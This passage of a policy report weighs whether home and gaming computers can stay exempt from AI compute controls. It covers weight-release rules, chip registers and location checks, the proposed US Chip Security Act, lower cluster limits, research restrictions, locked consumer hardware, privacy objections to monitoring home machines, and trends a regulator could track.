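The exemption is also safe only if no dangerous model is available to run on a home computer. To restore this condition, a government could make developers test each model before publishing its weights, forbid publication if the model fails, and set security standards to prevent theft of the weights.

Officials would first have to know what the companies are building. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly outside audits or permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. Otherwise a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

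Withholding weights would hinder researchers, who use open-weight models to study how AI works, and businesses, which use them to keep their data in-house. A ban on releasing weights would also favour the few companies rich enough to serve their models from their own data centres.

No government can stop a developer in another country from publishing model weights, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A national rule can still give defenders time, as Anthropic did when it restricted its Mythos model about five months before a similarly capable open-weight model appeared. Lasting protection would need an agreement that included China.

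No rule can stop people from using models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They accept that governments can't prevent this use, and aim only to prevent large amounts of further training.

### Tracking new chips

Chip tracking mainly protects the condition that exempt machines cannot usefully be combined. If an authority knows where new chips go, it can notice a buyer quietly assembling a large cluster.

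Barnett wants governments to look for existing stockpiles and to limit direct purchases of AI chips by small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of data-centre chips based on their makers' records, followed by a register and random inspections. They would require registration even for fairly slow data-centre chips, because a register costs little and makes it much easier to add stricter oversight later. For gaming cards they suggest a lighter check, in which distributors might have to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

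An authority could track AI chips without tracking gaming cards by following high-bandwidth memory from the factory. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI chips are recognisable by their large amounts of this fast memory, which comes mostly from two or three companies. Gaming cards use a cheaper type, so the scheme would leave them out, but it would include the DGX Station, whose AI chip uses high-bandwidth memory.

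A location check can show whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

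The United States is close to requiring something similar for exported chips. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the bill includes three acts on chip exports and that Congress is on track to pass it within days. Both chambers still had to hold their final votes as of 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

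The Chip Security Act is the most relevant of the three. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to help show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of a location check. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, and that the one-year deadline is too long.

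The act targets smuggling and would do little to make the consumer exemption safer. The March version does not cover a card that an American shop sells to an American customer. If the final definition of a covered chip follows the existing export thresholds, an RTX 5090 would need a security mechanism only if it were exported.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

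Security is also disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new weakness. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That reply is more convincing for data centres than for homes, because a gaming laptop's location usually reveals where its owner is, while that of a chip in a server rack reveals little about anyone.

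Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable for monitoring now and identity checks on their customers as achievable soon. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip, which would measure what the chip computes, is more ambitious and still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meter, and four more years before enough chips have it.

### Lowering the cluster threshold

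Scher and colleagues accept that their limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. The lower limit would reduce what an unmonitored cluster could train or run, but a single gaming PC would still be far below it.

The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

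Halving the limit doesn't gain much time. If methods improve threefold a year, it takes less than eight months before the smaller cluster can do what the larger one could. If they improve tenfold, it takes less than four. A limit of 8 would also still allow the 18 RTX 5090s that can hold Amazon's Ergo, so a memory limit of the kind Barnett suggests would restrict inference more.

University laboratories and small companies would bear most of the burden. Some might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. If the US government took the chips outright, the Constitution would require it to pay for them, at about $250,000 for eight H100s in 2025 prices.

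Enforcement is a bigger problem, because clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are hard to find. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could visit a suspected secret site at short notice, but only if the whole executive council agreed, and at most 20 times a year in each country. This might be enough to catch a hidden data centre but not to check thousands of small clusters.

Governments would therefore have to rely mainly on domestic measures such as compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They could also start with clusters of more than 100,000 chips and move to smaller ones as inspectors gain experience. Scher and colleagues compare this staged approach with the test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. That precedent suggests that governments may prefer leaving a gap to adopting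 a rule they can't check.

### Restricting research

Most of the measures so far don't address the main cause of the problem, which is that training keeps getting cheaper. Article VIII of the draft agreement tries to address it by restricting research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training outside monitored facilities. It also covers better AI chips and better ways of making them. Scher and colleagues would consider adding consumer hardware designed to train AI efficiently.

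The agreement's technical body would sort this research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let the authorities review it, while "banned" research would have to stop, along with its funding, teaching and publication. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code would have evidence of forbidden research.

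If they worked, these restrictions would protect home computers better than any rule about hardware. At a pace of 3× a year, an 80-fold training margin lasts four years. If the restrictions halved that pace, so that two years brought the progress one year brings now, the margin would last eight years. If methods stopped improving completely and chips kept getting 1.3 times faster each year, it would last almost 17.

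Restricting research into cheaper training methods could seriously harm science. Such methods also save electricity and let poorer laboratories take part in research. Officials would have to decide which useful projects were too general to allow. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that it is necessary because capabilities would keep rising through better methods if only compute were limited.

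Free speech is another difficulty, because a training method is an idea that can be published in a short paper. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen worked it out. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

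Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. The United States treated it as a controlled military technology until 1996, but the RSA algorithm still spread. AI methods resemble cryptography more than bomb design in that many people outside government already know and have a use for them.

Verification would depend on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic training in AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but are less confident that agencies would notice a few researchers working on a new approach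 with ordinary hardware.

They reply that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone, because most researchers want a legal job and would move to other work if funding and publication ended. This is plausible for progress that needs large teams, but less reassuring about a single breakthrough. One breakthrough could cut the compute needed several-fold, and others could use it as soon as they learned of it.

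Research restrictions also interfere with scientists' lives far more than chip tracking does. Supporters of these restrictions would accept close scrutiny of a few thousand people to avoid monitoring everyone with a computer.

### Changing what shops sell

Governments could also make new consumer machines less useful for AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on hardware that can run any software or has very fast network connections. Makers would then have a reason to sell most of their powerful chips in machines like today's game consoles.

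A game console checks each program for a digital signature from an approved company and makes it difficult to run anything else. If powerful graphics cards worked this way, most owners could not use them to train a model or run one they had downloaded. Slower network connections would make it harder to combine many cards. New machines could therefore meet all three conditions of the exemption without reporting anything about their owners.

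Most people who only play games might not notice the restrictions, but students who learn to program AI on gaming cards would lose a good deal, as would artists, engineers and scientists who use the same cards for their own software. Somebody would also have to decide which programs to approve, and a company or government with that power could misuse it. With a tax instead of a ban, people could still buy an unrestricted machine at a higher price.

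The most serious weakness is that people already own many unrestricted cards, which governments could not realistically recall. If a tenth of them broke or went out of use each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. The remaining cards would also become more useful in that time, as the RTX 3090 has since 2020.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie doubt that strict controls on new cards would be worthwhile. They still see some value in the mild version, since it would make large stockpiles of new cards harder to build. The old cards are also a reason to act early, because each year of unrestricted sales adds to the number that later rules can't cover.

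### Monitoring home computers

As a last resort, an authority could monitor home computers directly. Each machine would need software or a chip that recorded what it ran and reported anything suspicious. Barnett mentions a less direct method, in which internet providers would look for patterns of data transfer that suggest distributed training. He doubts this would work against a skilled adversary, and it could not detect a model running on a single computer.

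The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for surveillance on this scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use such a bomb, and the threat of punishment would not deter them all. To survive, a society would have to stop every attempt in advance, and Bostrom argues that this could require constant surveillance of everyone.

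Bostrom presents this as a hypothesis that nobody can confidently reject, and he acknowledges that a government could use such surveillance to oppress people. The argument would apply to home computers only if a single machine were enough to cause a catastrophe, no defence were adequate, and it were too late to prevent the technology or keep it from spreading. The last condition matters because Bostrom also lists restricting technological development as a possible response. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic but that narrow limits on particularly dangerous technologies may be feasible. Article VIII is an attempt at such a limit.

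Even a monitoring system that worked perfectly would carry the risks to privacy and political freedom that justify the exemption, because it would need access to much of what a computer does in order to distinguish dangerous programs from harmless ones. People who knew this might avoid sensitive subjects on their own machines.

Existing law would be a serious obstacle to continuously scanning every home computer. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to describe what the police may search. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that people have a right to the confidentiality and integrity of their computers. The state may secretly search one only if there is evidence of a concrete danger to something as important as human life, and normally only with a judge's approval. In 2014, the European Union's highest court struck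 down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store records of nearly everyone's communications. Scanning home computers would be much more intrusive than storing those records.

Monitoring home computers also poses practical problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, monitors a little over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras. Millions of homes have gaming computers, and existing computers have no secure reporting chip.

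False alarms alone could overwhelm the inspectors. Ansari cites a program that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests on a supercomputer whose operators cooperated. If a similar program monitored 10 million home computers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, inspectors would face 500,000 false alarms. Even a correct alarm would show only that somebody was training a model, which is usually harmless.

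If one missed computer is enough to cause a catastrophe, surveillance that misses many gives little protection while still placing its full burden on the public. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can reply that even intrusive and unreliable surveillance is better than a catastrophe, but this assumes that the surveillance would prevent the catastrophe.

### Whether such surveillance can be avoided

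In 2026, people concerned about AI risk debated online whether a ban on dangerous AI must lead to surveillance. The essay that started the debate accepted that rules about as light as nuclear inspection, such as a ban on AI data centres or powerful GPUs, might seriously slow AI. But it argued that these rules would eventually have to become drastically more costly or invasive, because dangerous AI would become possible on ordinary computers.

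One critic argued that the exemption could stay safe for more than a century, because governments can also halt the progress that would make it unsafe. They could stop the development of more efficient chips and training methods, and require chips costing more than about $1,000 to run only approved programs. The critic was about 85 per cent confident that ending industrial-scale investment would be enough, since independent researchers would not reach the danger point any time soon. The critic's model was nuclear weapons, which few people work on making cheaper, partly because of the law and the stigma.

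Other participants questioned the comparison. One pointed out that academics are free to study new kinds of laser, even though this might lead to a cheap way of enriching uranium. Another expected many more people to want to work on AI methods than on warheads, so a ban would have to restrict more speech. A third thought that within 10 to 15 years, at current rates of progress, computers too small to be noticed as data centres might train better models than today's.

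The critic and an opponent also disagreed about what counts as invasive. The critic saw little harm in an approved-programs rule, since phones and game consoles already work that way. The opponent replied that no law requires this of phones, and that anyone who dislikes it can buy an ordinary computer. But the opponent was willing to call the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspection if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply.

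The critic also conceded that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency might justify giving up substantial civil liberties, and that if a 2026 laptop could ever train a dangerous model, only drastic measures would be left.

The arithmetic supports the critic only if the halt covers chips as well as methods, in which case the training margin would never close. If methods stopped improving but chips kept getting 1.3 times faster each year, even a margin of 8,000 would close in about 34 years.

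It is less certain whether methods would stop improving without industrial investment. Barnett's count of past innovations suggests that small groups could keep making progress, while Gundlach and colleagues expect such groups to miss the most important methods.

The whole exchange was about training, but halting research and chip development comes too late if somebody has already published a dangerous model that runs on a gaming card. A government that wants to avoid surveillance therefore has at least as much reason to control model releases as to control research.

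### Knowing when to act

Barnett warns that there are no clear "points of no return" in model abilities or in the number of untracked chips, so he recommends acting early.

He also rates how easily governments could reverse each kind of failure. In his view, they could recover from a monitoring failure inside data centres and, with difficulty, from the spread of untracked hardware. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. By this reasoning, an authority should worry most about algorithms and model weights, even though hardware is easier to count.

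Even without a clear limit, a regulator could watch several trends. The table gives a recent figure for each.

| What to watch | Recent figure | What a worrying change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Least compute needed for a given test score | Fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers | Home computers can train more capable models |
| Lag of the best model that fits on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months on general tests (2025) | Dangerous abilities reach homes sooner |
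| Memory of the top gaming card | 32 gigabytes | Larger models fit on one card |
| Largest training run over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (2026) | Scattered machines can train together |
| US price of an RTX 5090 | Over $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch | Someone may be stockpiling cards |

None of these measures danger directly. General test scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and card prices rise for many reasons. A more useful programme would, every few months, take the best model that runs on one gaming card, remove its safeguards, and test it in secure conditions for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

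An authority could also find out what home training will produce before anyone at home does. Running at half speed, 1,000 H100s could do all the training that an RTX 5090 can do in two years in under four hours. The authority could use the best public methods to train models with that much compute and then test them, although it would miss any methods that companies or individuals kept secret. The draft agreement's monitoring of medium-sized training runs has a similar purpose.

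Such tests would give good warning of gradual progress, but Scher and colleagues point out that a major innovation could come with little warning.

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. Ansari cites an estimate that a new mechanism inside the chip would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 in that time, so work would have to begin while the margin was still at least that large. The RTX 5090's margin below 10^24 FLOP is only 76, so if dangerous models begin at that level, it is already too late to rely on new hardware in home computers. If they begin at 10^26 FLOP, the margin is 7,600, and work would have to start almost immediately to allow for the longer estimate.

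A rule about publishing weights or registering data-centre chips could take effect much sooner, since nobody would have to design or replace hardware. Such rules also do less harm if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, because a government can repeal them.
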